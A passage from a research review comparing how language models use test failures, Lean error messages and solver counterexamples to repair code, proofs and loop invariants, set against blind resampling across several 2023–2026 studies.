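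The choice of tasks probably matters more. Verma retried every task that a model had failed once, and blind resampling with a 1.5B model solved 42% of them. İşcan kept only tasks that a model had failed eight times, and blind resampling solved 9%. When many retries succeed without useful feedback, its effect is harder to detect. İşcan's prompts also contained the best program so far and up to six failed tests, which may have been more useful for repair than the latest failed attempt.

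The later study differs from the first in many ways, so its result is hard to attribute to any one of them. It tested a controller rather than a plain list of failed tests, and a difference of two tasks in 40 could easily be chance. It also scored programs on the visible tests alone, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the first study would still have favored failed tests over the placebo on that measure, by 35 cases to 15.

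Despite their disagreement about content, neither Verma nor İşcan found that a failed program with real test results was better than blind resampling.

### How many rounds are useful

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, tested four existing repair tools and a simple baseline with three low-cost models, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and soon after the fifth to seventh, further gains were close to zero. The improvement curves had similar shapes for different models using the same tool.

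The study had no resampling control, so it does not establish that feedback stops being useful after three or four rounds. Success under blind resampling also levels off, because the easier tasks succeed early and the remaining ones have a low chance on every attempt. Verma saw the same flattening in all four conditions, where the first two retries produced about half of the possible gain and the seventh added almost nothing.

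One comparison by Kiecker and colleagues suggests that content can matter a lot. They ran a code-generation tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, with and without the tests in the first prompt. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when the prompt left out the tests, but added less than 5% when it included them. An extra attempt is unlikely to explain such a large difference. When the tests were left out, the first round of feedback probably supplied requirements, such as the format of the result, that were otherwise in the prompt from the start. A verifier's feedback is less likely to produce this kind of gain because it normally comes with the full specification.

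### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison of real feedback, placebo feedback and blind resampling for the leading models of 2026. The closest experiments on larger models each lack at least one of these controls.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair with resampling on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with five attempts for each method.

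| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The smallest model did better with resampling, and the larger ones did as well or better with repair. This fits the idea that anchoring harms stronger models less. But repair led by only four problems in one case and six in another, and Arimbur used no randomness for repair and a good deal for resampling, which could explain those leads. The experiment also had no placebo. Together, the seven models that Arimbur tested for repair fixed about 77% of errors from undefined names and about 45% of failed assertions. Failed assertions are the errors most like counterexamples, since they show a wrong result but not its cause, but their repair rate may be lower simply because the bugs behind them are harder.

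*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with and without the ability to run code on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 64% of the tasks when it could run code and 63% when it could not, and it used 56% fewer tokens without running code. Across Claude Code and Codex with GPT-5.2, the average difference in solve rate was 1.25 percentage points, which was not significant.

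In 81–100% of the agents' failed cases, the patch passed the tests the agent ran and failed only the official ones, so the agent never saw a counterexample to its final patch. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents ignored useful counterexamples. A verifier, which covers all inputs, would have been more likely to reject these patches. The models may also have seen some of the bugs in training, since SWE-bench is public. Lin and colleagues tried to address this with an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 10% either way.

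Running code seems to matter more when the model knows less about the task. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents simple problems in deliberately obscure languages and varied how often they could run their programs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems when allowed more runs in both languages tested, Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 solved few problems however many runs it had.

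The extra runs let the agents try more drafts before submitting, although the number of graded submissions stayed at three per problem. Without a placebo, it is impossible to separate the value of those drafts from the value of the output. In one Brainfuck problem, Opus first submitted a program it had written by hand. The submission failed, and the response gave only the number of hidden tests passed, with no failing input. Opus then wrote a Python script to generate a new program instead of editing the old one, and the new program passed.

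## Whether error messages help models repair Lean proofs

A Lean prompt already contains the full theorem statement, so an error message can only add information about a failed attempt. Li and Li tested whether this information helps a model repair the attempt and whether repair works better than starting a new proof.

### One failed proof under different prompts

The problems come from MiniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems stated in Lean. Li and Li selected 167 that Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, had solved in fewer than a quarter of its screening attempts, and usually in none. For each problem they saved one failed proof and Lean's error message. They ran Qwen with thinking mode disabled. They also tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialized in Lean, on 137 of the same problems with its own failed proofs.

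For each prompt, the model wrote four independent proofs, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one. The simplest prompt in the table contained the theorem and the instruction "Produce a correct, complete proof." The others added a notice that a previous attempt had failed, and most also included a failed proof, an error message or both. A matched wrong error was a message from another problem, with the same broad type as the real error and a similar length.

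| Prompt | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and correct error | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| Correct error alone | 41 | 30 |
| Matched wrong error alone | 47 | 32 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Thirty of the problems were impossible with any prompt because their statements use notation that the current version of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, no longer accepts. Leaving them out makes the differences about a fifth larger but doesn't change any of the conclusions.

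With the failed proof in the prompt, Qwen solved 14 fewer problems when the correct error was replaced with one from a random problem. A matched wrong error caused a drop of about the same size. The evidence that Qwen's repairs depended on the error's content is moderate. The 95% interval for the difference between correct and matched errors is 1.8 to 13.8 percentage points, and the result remains statistically significant after a lenient correction for multiple comparisons but not after a strict one.

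When Qwen wasn't shown the failed proof, the content of the error made no detectable difference. It solved 41 problems with the correct error, 39 with a random one and 47 with a matched one. Li and Li then collected 16 more attempts per problem for the correct and random errors, and the correct ones led by only 1.7 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 5.6. This is unsurprising, since a model can't do much with a message about a particular line if it can't see the line.

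Qwen solved fewer problems by repair than with the plain instruction, but its individual attempts succeeded about equally often (106 of 668 for repair and 110 for the instruction). DeepSeek-Prover did far worse with repair, and the correct error message didn't help it.

### Copying the failed proof

When Li and Li included a model's own failed proof in the prompt, Qwen copied it exactly, apart from comments and spacing, 16.6% of the time and DeepSeek-Prover 60.8%. None of the copies passed. When they substituted a failed proof of another theorem, the copying rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%, and the number of solved problems rose to about the level reached with no proof in the prompt. The harm therefore came from the model's own attempt rather than from the extra length or the presence of a bad proof. Verma's small code models also anchored on their own attempts.

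The correct error message reduced Qwen's exact copies of the old proof from 111 to 76 of 668 but did not reduce near-copies. With the message, Qwen seems to have tried different tactics but kept most of the old proof.

The experiment doesn't establish that copying causes the failures. Qwen copied almost as often on 117 of its problems as on the other 50, yet showing it the failed proof reduced the number solved of the 117 only from 12 to 10. Qwen solved so few of these problems even without seeing the failed proof that a larger loss would have been hard to see.

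### Obsolete syntax and renamed lemmas

Most of the error messages' effect on Qwen came from the other 50 problems. The saved proofs for these problems used the older Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. A Lean 3 proof opens with the keyword `begin`, which Lean 4 usually reports as an unknown identifier.

| Prompt | Lean 3 proofs (50) | Other proofs (117) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31 | 14 |
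| Failure notice | 21 | 12 |
| Failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Failed proof and correct error | 25 | 15 |
| Failed proof and matched wrong error | 15 | 12 |

After seeing a Lean 3 proof, Qwen mostly wrote Lean 3 again. Of its new attempts, 73.5% contained `begin`, compared with 32.5% when the prompt had only the failure notice. The correct error message often prevented this. In one repair, Qwen kept the sequence of steps and replaced the `begin` and `end` markers and the commas with their Lean 4 equivalents. Such a repair does use the error's content, but it corrects the language version rather than the mathematics. On the same 50 problems, the plain instruction worked better than the correct error message.

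DeepSeek-Prover had a similar problem with outdated Mathlib names, which the errors couldn't solve. Eighteen of its saved errors were for unknown names, all of which had been valid in the 2024 version of Mathlib but had since changed. For example, `add_right_neg` is now `add_neg_cancel`. When the prompt included the failed proof and the correct error, DeepSeek-Prover reused the rejected name in about 94% of attempts on these problems. The error identified the unknown name but didn't include its replacement, and a model trained on the old library may have had no way to find the new name. DeepSeek-Prover's failure to benefit from errors is therefore weak evidence about models trained on the current library.

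### The wording of the request

Small changes in wording mattered as much as the error messages. Qwen solved 15 problems when given only the theorem, and 45 when also instructed to produce a correct, complete proof. It solved 46 with the failure notice instead of the instruction, but only 33 with both. It solved between 42 and 49 with each of five prompts that combined the instruction with a string of random words.

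The measured benefit of the error message also depended on the instruction. Adding the correct error to the failed proof gained 22 problems with the instruction and five without it. A developer who compared a first attempt without the instruction to a repair prompt with it would have seen an improvement from 15 problems to 40, and might have attributed the whole gain to Lean's feedback.

### Up to 64 attempts

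In a repair loop, the failed proofs change from one attempt to the next. Li and Li tested such loops on 11 problems per model, with ten runs of up to 64 attempts under each condition. Each prompt contained as many recent failed proofs and their errors as would fit, typically the last seven for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. The table gives the share of runs that found a proof, with an equivalent estimate for fresh attempts.

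| Kept from earlier attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and correct errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Correct errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong errors only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

Showing Qwen the correct error messages with its failed proofs nearly doubled its success compared with the failed proofs alone. Fixing obsolete syntax can't explain this gain, because under 1% of the failed attempts in these runs had Lean 3 errors. This is stronger evidence than the single-step experiment gave that Qwen can use what Lean reports about its mathematics or tactics. But about two thirds of Qwen's attempts in these runs exactly repeated an earlier proof, whereas none did when the history contained only error messages.

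Qwen scored 18.3 points higher with fresh attempts than with repair using correct error messages, but the interval is wide enough to include a small advantage for repair. For DeepSeek-Prover, fresh attempts were clearly better, by 50.7 points. There were too few problems for smaller differences to mean much. DeepSeek-Prover did best when given wrong error messages and no proofs, but this does not show that wrong messages help it.

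Comparing the two methods by number of attempts favors repair, because its prompts are much longer. A repair attempt used over 9,000 input tokens on average with either model, while a fresh attempt used fewer than 150. With a limit of 200,000 tokens per run, repair trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points with Qwen, a difference of borderline significance, and by 73.5 points with DeepSeek-Prover. When only generated tokens counted toward the limit, repair matched fresh attempts with Qwen at 20,000 tokens but still trailed by 28.2 points with DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000.

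For these two models, then, discarding a failed proof works better than reusing it. It is uncertain whether this holds more widely. Li and Li did no additional training, switched off Qwen's thinking, and checked proofs with a much newer library than the one DeepSeek-Prover was trained on. The single-step results also use only one failed proof per problem, and Qwen's failed proofs came from an earlier run and had syntax errors more often than its current ones.

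### Models trained to repair proofs

Several papers on trained repair models report the opposite result. An early one, *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023), used Isabelle, another proof assistant, and trained one language model to write whole proofs and a second to repair them. Each of the repair model's training examples contained a theorem, a failed proof by the first model and Isabelle's error message, with the human-written proof as the target. In one example, a correct proof by induction over a set names a rule that covers infinite sets. The failed proof started the induction without naming that rule, and Isabelle returned an error saying it could not determine which induction rule to use.

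Repair proved about 95 more of the 6,336 theorems (1.5%) than using the same computation to generate new proofs. First and Ringer report that the error message was crucial to this gain. But the gain is small, and the second model was trained to produce the human proof rather than an edited version of the failed one, so its training also taught it to write proofs from scratch.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained a Lean prover to correct failed proofs. They started with examples of corrected proofs, then used reinforcement learning in which half the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to correct a failed one. The larger, 32-billion-parameter model solved 88.1% of MiniF2F with 32 samples per problem, and two rounds of correction after each failed sample raised this to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a harder collection from a university competition, correction raised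 the number of problems solved from 43 to 57.

Part of these gains could come from the extra attempts, since allowing two corrections can triple the number of proofs the model tries. The results for larger budgets are more informative. With 1,024 samples and up to two corrections of each, at most 3,072 proofs, the model solved 92.6% of MiniF2F. With 8,192 samples and no corrections, it solved 92.2%, one problem fewer. Correction seems to have saved many attempts, but few MiniF2F problems were left to solve by then, and the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 8,192 uncorrected samples than with correction.

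APRIL, the dataset of 260,000 repair examples from Wang and colleagues, shows how much the choice of training errors matters. Wang and colleagues broke correct proofs in four ways and kept the versions that Lean rejected. They replaced a theorem with a related one, replaced tactics with similar ones, or had a language model rewrite either a single line or the whole end of the proof. With one try per broken proof, their small model repaired 27.4% after training, slightly more than the 26.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2. They caution that Goedel-Prover normally makes many attempts, so this comparison doesn't measure how well either model proves theorems.

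The breakdown by error type is less encouraging. The table compares the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 before and after training on APRIL.

| How the proof was broken | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced tactics | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Replaced theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| One line rewritten by a model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| End of proof rewritten by a model | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The improvement is limited to mechanical substitutions. The training made almost no difference on the rewritten lines, which probably resemble a prover's own mistakes more closely. The model may have learned mainly to recognize and reverse the substitutions. All the models received the correct error message, so the results don't show how much their accuracy depends on it.

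### Repairing only the latest attempt

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained provers on their own failures. They observed that Lean's errors fall into a few common types, so a repair learned on one theorem might work on another. Three messages accounted for over half of one prover's errors on MiniF2F. For each training problem, they paired a failed proof with a correct one by the same prover, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning connecting them. The prover then tried to repair its own new failures and trained on the repairs that succeeded. Its prompts contain only the theorem and the current failed proof, with each error inserted at the line where it occurred.

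At test time, the basic version of the system chooses at random between starting again and repairing any of its earlier attempts. With 64 attempts, it starts afresh about five times and spends the other 59 on repairs. If a fresh proof succeeds with probability d and a repair with probability r, the chance of solving the problem is roughly

1 − (1 − d)^5 × (1 − r)^59

compared with 1 − (1 − d)^64 for fresh attempts alone. Repair is therefore better exactly when r is larger than d. This simple condition assumes that all repairs of a problem are equally promising, but it makes some of the disagreement easier to understand. In Li and Li's single-step experiment, the two rates for Qwen were almost equal, at about 16%. On a harder collection, d may be close to zero, and then even a small chance of a successful repair is worth having.

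On PutnamBench, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 32 of 660 problems in 64 fresh attempts. It solved 46 when the system could also repair, and 63 after the new training. Training only on correct proofs gave 28, so the gain did not come from additional training in general. With 256 attempts, the trained repairer solved 104, compared with 44 for the model trained only on correct proofs. The trained repairer and the original model making fresh attempts used almost the same reported total of input and output tokens, though the averages in the same paper don't quite match these totals. With similar token use, repair more than doubled the number of solved problems, whereas in Li and Li's experiments it fell further behind.

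These results warrant some caution because the original Goedel-Prover-V2 scored lower here than in its developers' own tests, where it solved 43 problems with half as many attempts. The newer version of Lean used here may be one reason. If so, some of the successful repairs may have fixed outdated names, much as Qwen's fixed outdated syntax.

The repair rates by error type fit this possibility. On hard MiniF2F problems, the trained model removed 1.38% of unknown-identifier errors but only 0.07% of errors where `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, failed to find a proof. An unknown name has an obvious fix, but a failed search may mean that the inequality needs another lemma or does not follow.

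Li, Tian and Wang also compared continuous repair with fresh attempts by trained models on MiniF2F. They defined hard problems as those the original prover had failed to solve in 64 attempts. For one prover, repair solved 11 of 55 hard problems and fresh attempts solved six. For Goedel-Prover, repair solved five of 38 and fresh attempts solved four. On 26 problems of medium difficulty for Goedel-Prover, fresh attempts solved 20 and repair solved 16. The numbers are small, and the definition of "hard" favors repair because it selects problems on which fresh attempts had already failed.

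### An agent with a stronger model

Repair can also work well without special training. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent, AxProverBase, adding its parts one at a time. They tested it on 100 PutnamBench problems with Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model. Twenty independent attempts solved only about 5% of the problems, and the other models in the study did no better. The largest improvement came when the agent received its previous attempt with Lean's feedback and revised it, up to 50 times.

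Memory gave the second largest gain. The agent did better when it saw its last five attempts instead of one, and better still when it kept short notes on what it had learned so far. With the notes, it found 7% more proofs than with the five attempts, and the total cost was 20% lower. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web added less. When run on all of PutnamBench with a larger thinking budget, the full agent solved 54.7% of the problems.

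*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports a similar contrast, though the evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one problem in the 2025 Putnam competition. The system proved that problem in five rounds of refinement after ten independent attempts had failed.

### Do training and context explain the difference?

Training probably explains part of how much models benefit from refinement. Goedel-Prover-V2 had already been trained to correct proofs before Li, Tian and Wang tested it, and further training on its own failures raised its PutnamBench score from 46 to 63. But Requena and colleagues used Claude without any such training and found that refinement helped a lot, so not every model needs it.

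Context management explains only part of these results. Long histories of failed proofs did badly in Li and Li's 64-attempt runs, and notes helped Claude. But the single-step prompts that hurt Qwen and DeepSeek-Prover contained only one failed proof, as do the prompts in *Compile to Compress*. Claude's largest gain also came with only the last attempt in its prompt. A short prompt is therefore not enough to make repair worthwhile, though it may help once repair works.

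Three other differences seem at least as important. The first is that Qwen had its thinking turned off, while Claude had a budget of 10,000 tokens for thinking and Goedel-Prover writes a long analysis before each proof. A model that first works out what the error implies may be less likely to copy the failed proof. Li and Li tested short critiques written by Qwen, which led to 42 solved problems, no more than the plain instruction did. But the prompt did not include the failed proof, so this result doesn't show whether reasoning makes repair safer.

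AxProverBase also differs in accepting unfinished proofs. The model can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean then reports the exact goal to be proved there. The next attempt can fill the gap and keep everything else. Filling a gap is a different task from repairing a proof that was supposed to be complete, and the model should copy most of its previous attempt when doing it. PutnamBench proofs can be long, so building them in stages may account for much of the gain.

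The last factor is how well the model knows the library. Within the same agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. Requena and colleagues found that 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's came from bad imports, often from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. The Gemini models made these mistakes even though the prompt specified the versions and they had search tools. DeepSeek-Prover's repeated use of renamed lemmas looks like a severe case of the same problem.

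No published experiment separates these explanations. The results of Requena and colleagues and of Li, Tian and Wang establish that revising a proof can be better than starting again. But neither group replaced the correct error messages with messages from other problems, so their results don't show how much the content of Lean's messages contributes. Running AxProverBase with swapped messages would test this directly.

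### When the lemma is false

All these systems assume that the proof they are repairing can be completed. This is usually reasonable for the main theorem, but models also add lemmas of their own, and some of these are false. If a lemma has a counterexample, no change of tactics will prove it, and the right response is to change the lemma or the plan that relies on it.

In an example from *Compile to Compress*, a model tried to prove that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n. It first tried to show by induction that 4^k leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 12, starting from k = 0. This is false at k = 0 because 4^0 is 1, and Lean reduced the first case to the unprovable goal `False`. The trained model abandoned this induction and proved the divisibility directly by induction on n, where the first case is 4 + 20 = 24. The model noted in its reasoning that it should not be trying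 to prove `False`, but it never mentioned the counterexample, that 4^0 is 1.

Lean's error was unusually clear in this case, since most Lean errors don't show whether the goal is false. Tools such as `plausible` for Lean and Nitpick for Isabelle search for counterexamples automatically, but they work less well on more abstract mathematics.

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce formal counterexamples. They made 575,000 practice problems, each by removing one assumption from a known theorem. For example, if a ≤ b and c ≥ 0, then a × c ≤ b × c. Removing c ≥ 0 makes the claim false, with a = 0, b = 1, c = −1 as a counterexample. One model proposes the values, and a second writes a Lean proof that they satisfy the remaining assumptions and violate the conclusion. Removing an assumption doesn't always make a theorem false, so only a verified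 proof confirms that a counterexample exists.

Correct answers are rare at first, so the models have little to learn from. Li, Li and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward for an easier step, proving that the assumption they had removed is violated. Any counterexample must violate it, because otherwise the original theorem would apply. In the example, this means proving that c is negative. A negative c isn't sufficient, because when a = b = 1 and c = −1, both products are −1 and the conclusion holds. With the extra reward, the models solved 49% of validation problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% without it.

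On 1,058 problems derived from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained models found and proved a counterexample for 222 on the first try, compared with 127 for the best existing prover. In the test most relevant to proof repair, they disproved 213 of 3,000 intermediate steps from a prover's proof attempts on the first try, compared with 144 for the best other models. The benchmarks contain errors, so these counts are not success rates.

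The proof-writing model sometimes used values other than the proposed ones. This is harmless when deciding whether to give up on a lemma, because any verified counterexample proves the lemma false. It matters more if a repair system gives the prover the proposed values as an explanation of what went wrong, since Lean may have checked different values.

Provers can also be trained on false statements. When Goedel-Prover-V2 failed on a problem during training, Lin and colleagues turned the unfinished goals from its attempt into new problems. Since some of these goals might be false, they also added the negation of each one, so that the model could learn to disprove as well as prove. They had good reason to suspect statements that resist proof, because people who checked a sample of unsolved problems from one older Lean dataset found that over 80% were incorrect translations of the original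 mathematics.

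## Whether the repaired proof rules out the failure it was shown

Most Lean errors contain no counterexample against which to test a repaired proof. A failed loop invariant usually fails in a particular state, and a tool can test whether the repaired proof still fails in that state. Most of the evidence on whether repairs rule out the failure they were shown therefore comes from Verus proofs and loop invariants.

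### Getting a readable counterexample from Verus

Before Verus calls Z3, it discards much of the information about Rust's data types and adds many variables. Yang and colleagues tried to recover a counterexample for a short function that finds the maximum of an array. Verus translated the function into a 7,083-line query, for which Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. They read the log by hand and worked out that an internal name, `Poly!val!31`, stood for an array element. Z3 had given that element a large arbitrary value, set the index to 537 and the array's length to 1,681, and left most other elements unspecified. Verus' developers have decided to stop supporting counterexamples because such values mislead users.

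ExVerus ignores this output and has the language model write a much smaller query about the source code. For the same function, the result was the short [−1, −1] example mentioned earlier. One round of repair has six steps:

1. ExVerus picks one error, and the model writes a short Python script that describes the failed check to Z3. The script keeps the program's variable names and fixes array lengths at small values such as 2, which avoids most quantifiers.
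2. Z3 solves the script and returns up to ten states. If the script fails or produces too few states, the model tries again.
3. If the error concerns an invariant, Verus tests each state by running one pass of the loop from it.
4. The model judges whether the states are reachable, and so whether the invariant is wrong or too weak.
5. Using a prompt written for that diagnosis, the model proposes five repairs.
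6. Verus checks the repairs. If one verifies, ExVerus stops. Otherwise it ranks them by how many of the states they block and starts the next round from the best one, for at most ten rounds.

The test in step 3 is necessary because Z3 only guarantees that a state satisfies the script, and the model may have translated the program badly. The prompt even includes the instruction to "prefer SAT over faithfulness when ambiguous", which favors a script that has a solution over an exact one that has none. For a preservation failure, the test is strict, requiring that the invariants hold before a pass through the loop and that one fail after it. For an entry failure, it only confirms that the invariant is false in the state, not that the program can reach the loop with those values. For other errors, such as failed assertions, the model works from untested states.

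A sample diagnosis for the maximum function shows that a state may not be a counterexample to the check it is given for. The model called the state unreachable because its maximum, 0, does not occur in [−1, −1], and concluded that the invariants were too weak. But the failing invariant, as quoted in the diagnosis, is that there is some j for which "0 ≤ j < i" implies that element j equals the maximum. Any j outside the range satisfies this, so no state can violate it. If the implication should have been an "and", the state violates the invariant before the pass begins, so it is not a counterexample to preservation either. The advice to strengthen the invariants was still sensible, since an invariant that is always true is as weak as possible.

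### What the counterexamples add

Yang and colleagues report that ExVerus solves 38% more tasks on average than AutoVerus, an earlier system with hand-written repair instructions for each type of error. Part of this difference comes from a change in Verus versions, not from counterexamples. AutoVerus' prompts were tailored to a 2024 version of Verus. In a rerun with GPT-4o, it solved 75.3% of VerusBench, a collection of proof tasks, with that version and 52.7% with the 2025 version used for the comparison.

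A simpler baseline is more informative. It gives the model the failed proof and Verus' error message, with no counterexample, for up to ten rounds. An intermediate version of ExVerus adds the counterexamples but leaves out the validation in step 3 and the specialized prompts and ranking in steps 5 and 6. It also includes general advice on repairing each type of error. The table gives the number of VerusBench tasks solved, calculated from the published percentages.

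| Model | Error messages | Counterexamples and advice | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88 of 146 | 94 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 101 | 96 | 105 |
| o4-mini | 101 | 100 | 109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 124 | 129 |

Adding counterexamples and advice changed the number of tasks solved by between −5 and +6. These differences are small for single runs with random sampling, and the advice may account for some of the gains. On 68 harder tasks adapted from HumanEval, Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 with error messages and 20 with counterexamples and advice, but 28 with the full system.

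The full system was better than both alternatives for every model on VerusBench. The gain may come from the validated states, the specialized prompts, the ranking or the extra attempts, because the full system generates five candidates in each round and the baseline apparently only one. A version with five candidates per round and no counterexamples would separate these explanations, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

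ExVerus was also less useful when the proof was missing an assertion. With GPT-4o on VerusBench, it solved 46.5% of the tasks that need many invariants, compared with 17.4% for AutoVerus. On tasks whose known solutions contain assertions, ExVerus solved 18.2% and AutoVerus 39.4%, even though AutoVerus used outdated prompts. This is probably because such assertions are often hints that Z3 needs to prove something true, in which case no counterexample exists to show what is missing.

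### How many repairs blocked the state

To measure blocking, Yang and colleagues built a set of 187 almost correct proofs. They had a language model damage verified proofs by strengthening, weakening or removing an invariant, and kept those that could be restored by changing a single invariant. With one round of repair per proof, ExVerus solved 106 when the prompt contained up to ten counterexamples and 100 when it contained one.

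The difference of six is weak evidence that more states help. The ranking can't explain the difference, because with only one round ExVerus succeeds if any candidate verifies, whatever its rank. The experiment also had no condition with zero counterexamples, so it does not establish how many of the 100 repairs needed a counterexample.

The researchers then compared the candidates that blocked a counterexample with those that did not.

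| Counterexamples in the prompt | Blocked by the candidate | Candidates | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 153 | 38 (25%) |
| One | The one shown | 243 | 172 (71%) |
| Up to ten | None | 83 | 32 (39%) |
| Up to ten | At least one | 245 | 158 (64%) |

When the prompt contained a single counterexample, 39% of the candidates failed to block it, and when it contained up to ten, a quarter of the candidates blocked none of them. These rates are high for an instruction as specific as "handle this case", although the models are from 2025 or earlier. The counts cover fewer than half of the 187 proofs, presumably those for which ExVerus found a state that passed validation, and the rates could be different for the rest.

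Candidates that blocked the state verified nearly three times as often as those that did not. The pattern is similar when counting tasks instead of candidates. With ten counterexamples, 41 of 51 tasks succeeded in the blocking group (80%, though the paper prints 64%), compared with nine of 21 in the other. Blocking is therefore a useful signal for choosing between candidates, but it does not show that responding to the counterexample caused the success, because a model that understands the program will tend to write invariants that both verify and block the state.

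Part of the association is also true by definition, because every verified candidate should have counted as blocking. The 38 and 32 exceptions are errors of the test. They could arise, for example, when an invariant fails on entry and the repair adds the missing fact earlier in the program. The proof then verifies, but the test covers only the loop, where the invariant is still false in the old state.

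With one counterexample, 71 candidates blocked the state it showed but still failed to verify. Some may have had an unrelated error. Others probably blocked that state but left similar ones, or blocked it with a false invariant.

### Repairs that fit only the case shown

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* gives an example of such a narrow repair. GPT-4o proposed an invariant that failed on entry for n = −1. Its revision handled n = −1 but failed for n = −2, as relaxing n ≥ 0 to n ≥ −1 would, and the next revision handled −2 but failed for another value. Every edit blocked the latest counterexample, but after several rounds GPT-4o returned to its first invariant and began repeating the same repairs.

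The study measured repair on 420 rejected invariants, two for each of 210 problems. When the prompt included the verifier's error, GPT-4o repaired 6% and Mistral-large 4%. In a separate test that also gave the values Z3 had found, the rates were 16% and 7%. The text describes the second test as adding both the failed condition and the values, but the example prompts for the two tests name the same failed condition and differ only in the values. The values therefore probably account for much of GPT-4o's improvement.

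Five out of six repairs failed, and some of the successes had nothing to do with logic. In one, GPT-4o deleted the stray word "code", which had made the invariant impossible to parse. The study did not compare repair with blind resampling, so fresh attempts might have done as well. In another part of the study, the prompts for ten problems included a correct invariant among the suggestions, but none of the 50 answers to each problem reproduced it. These models seem to have had trouble using relevant information of any kind, not only counterexamples.

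Reasoning models did far better on a similar task. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) connected three OpenAI models to Z3 and tested them on 133 small C programs. When Z3 rejected an invariant, the next prompt contained the counterexample and all previous proposals. Every model solved all 133 programs, while an earlier system based on GPT-4 solved 107.

| Model | Solved on the first proposal | Second | Third | Fourth |
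|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 128 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 95 | 28 | 8 | 2 |

Bharti and colleagues describe the process as converging in one to five rounds thanks to solver feedback, but in their table feedback plays a much smaller role. o1 never received a counterexample, and o1-mini needed one repair for each of five programs. Only o3-mini had a substantial number of failures. It fixed 28 of its 38 at the first repair and never needed more than four proposals for any program, including the first. Some of these repairs may have corrected syntax, because Z3's parsing errors went into the prompt in the same way as counterexamples, and the paper does not report how many of each there were.

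One repair rules out the counterexample the model was shown. The model had proposed the invariant sn = i − 1, but Z3 found that this allows the loop to end with i = 0, size = −2 and sn = −1, which violates the postcondition. The model then added i ≥ 1 and i ≤ size + 1, both of which are false in that state. Both also describe the loop in general, whereas GPT-4o's edits for n = −1 were exceptions for one case.

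The evidence mostly suggests that, between the two studies, reasoning models learned to write invariants rather than to use counterexamples. The studies used different programs and prompts, Bharti and colleagues had no condition without counterexamples, and the models may have seen the benchmark's programs in training, since it had been public since 2018. Only the 38 programs that o3-mini failed at first provide much evidence about repair, and it might have solved many of them on a second attempt without feedback.

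### Making sure that a state stays blocked

Stronger models still cycle through failed repairs when the problem is hard enough. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose complete invariants for 29 protocols and returned any failure to the model. It solved 23, but on a version of two-phase commit, in which a group of computers votes on whether to carry out a transaction, it made 44 attempts and ran out of time.

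Each attempt was a plausible combination of 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct. But Opus often included a clause that allowed an abort signal only if some computer had not voted yes. That clause is false when a computer votes yes and then crashes. The counterexample showed that the combination failed but did not identify the faulty clause, and Opus alternated between variants.

Cao and colleagues then divided the task using IC3, a model-checking algorithm that builds an invariant from clauses, each of which excludes some bad states. Their system, IC3Syn, uses a conventional program to find a state that leads to a violation and trace backwards from it to a state with no possible predecessors. Opus proposes 10 to 15 clauses that would exclude that state. A model checker discards clauses that are false in some reachable state and ranks the others by how many known bad states they exclude.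 The system accepts a clause only if it holds initially and a further check confirms that the protocol's steps preserve it, given the clauses accepted so far.

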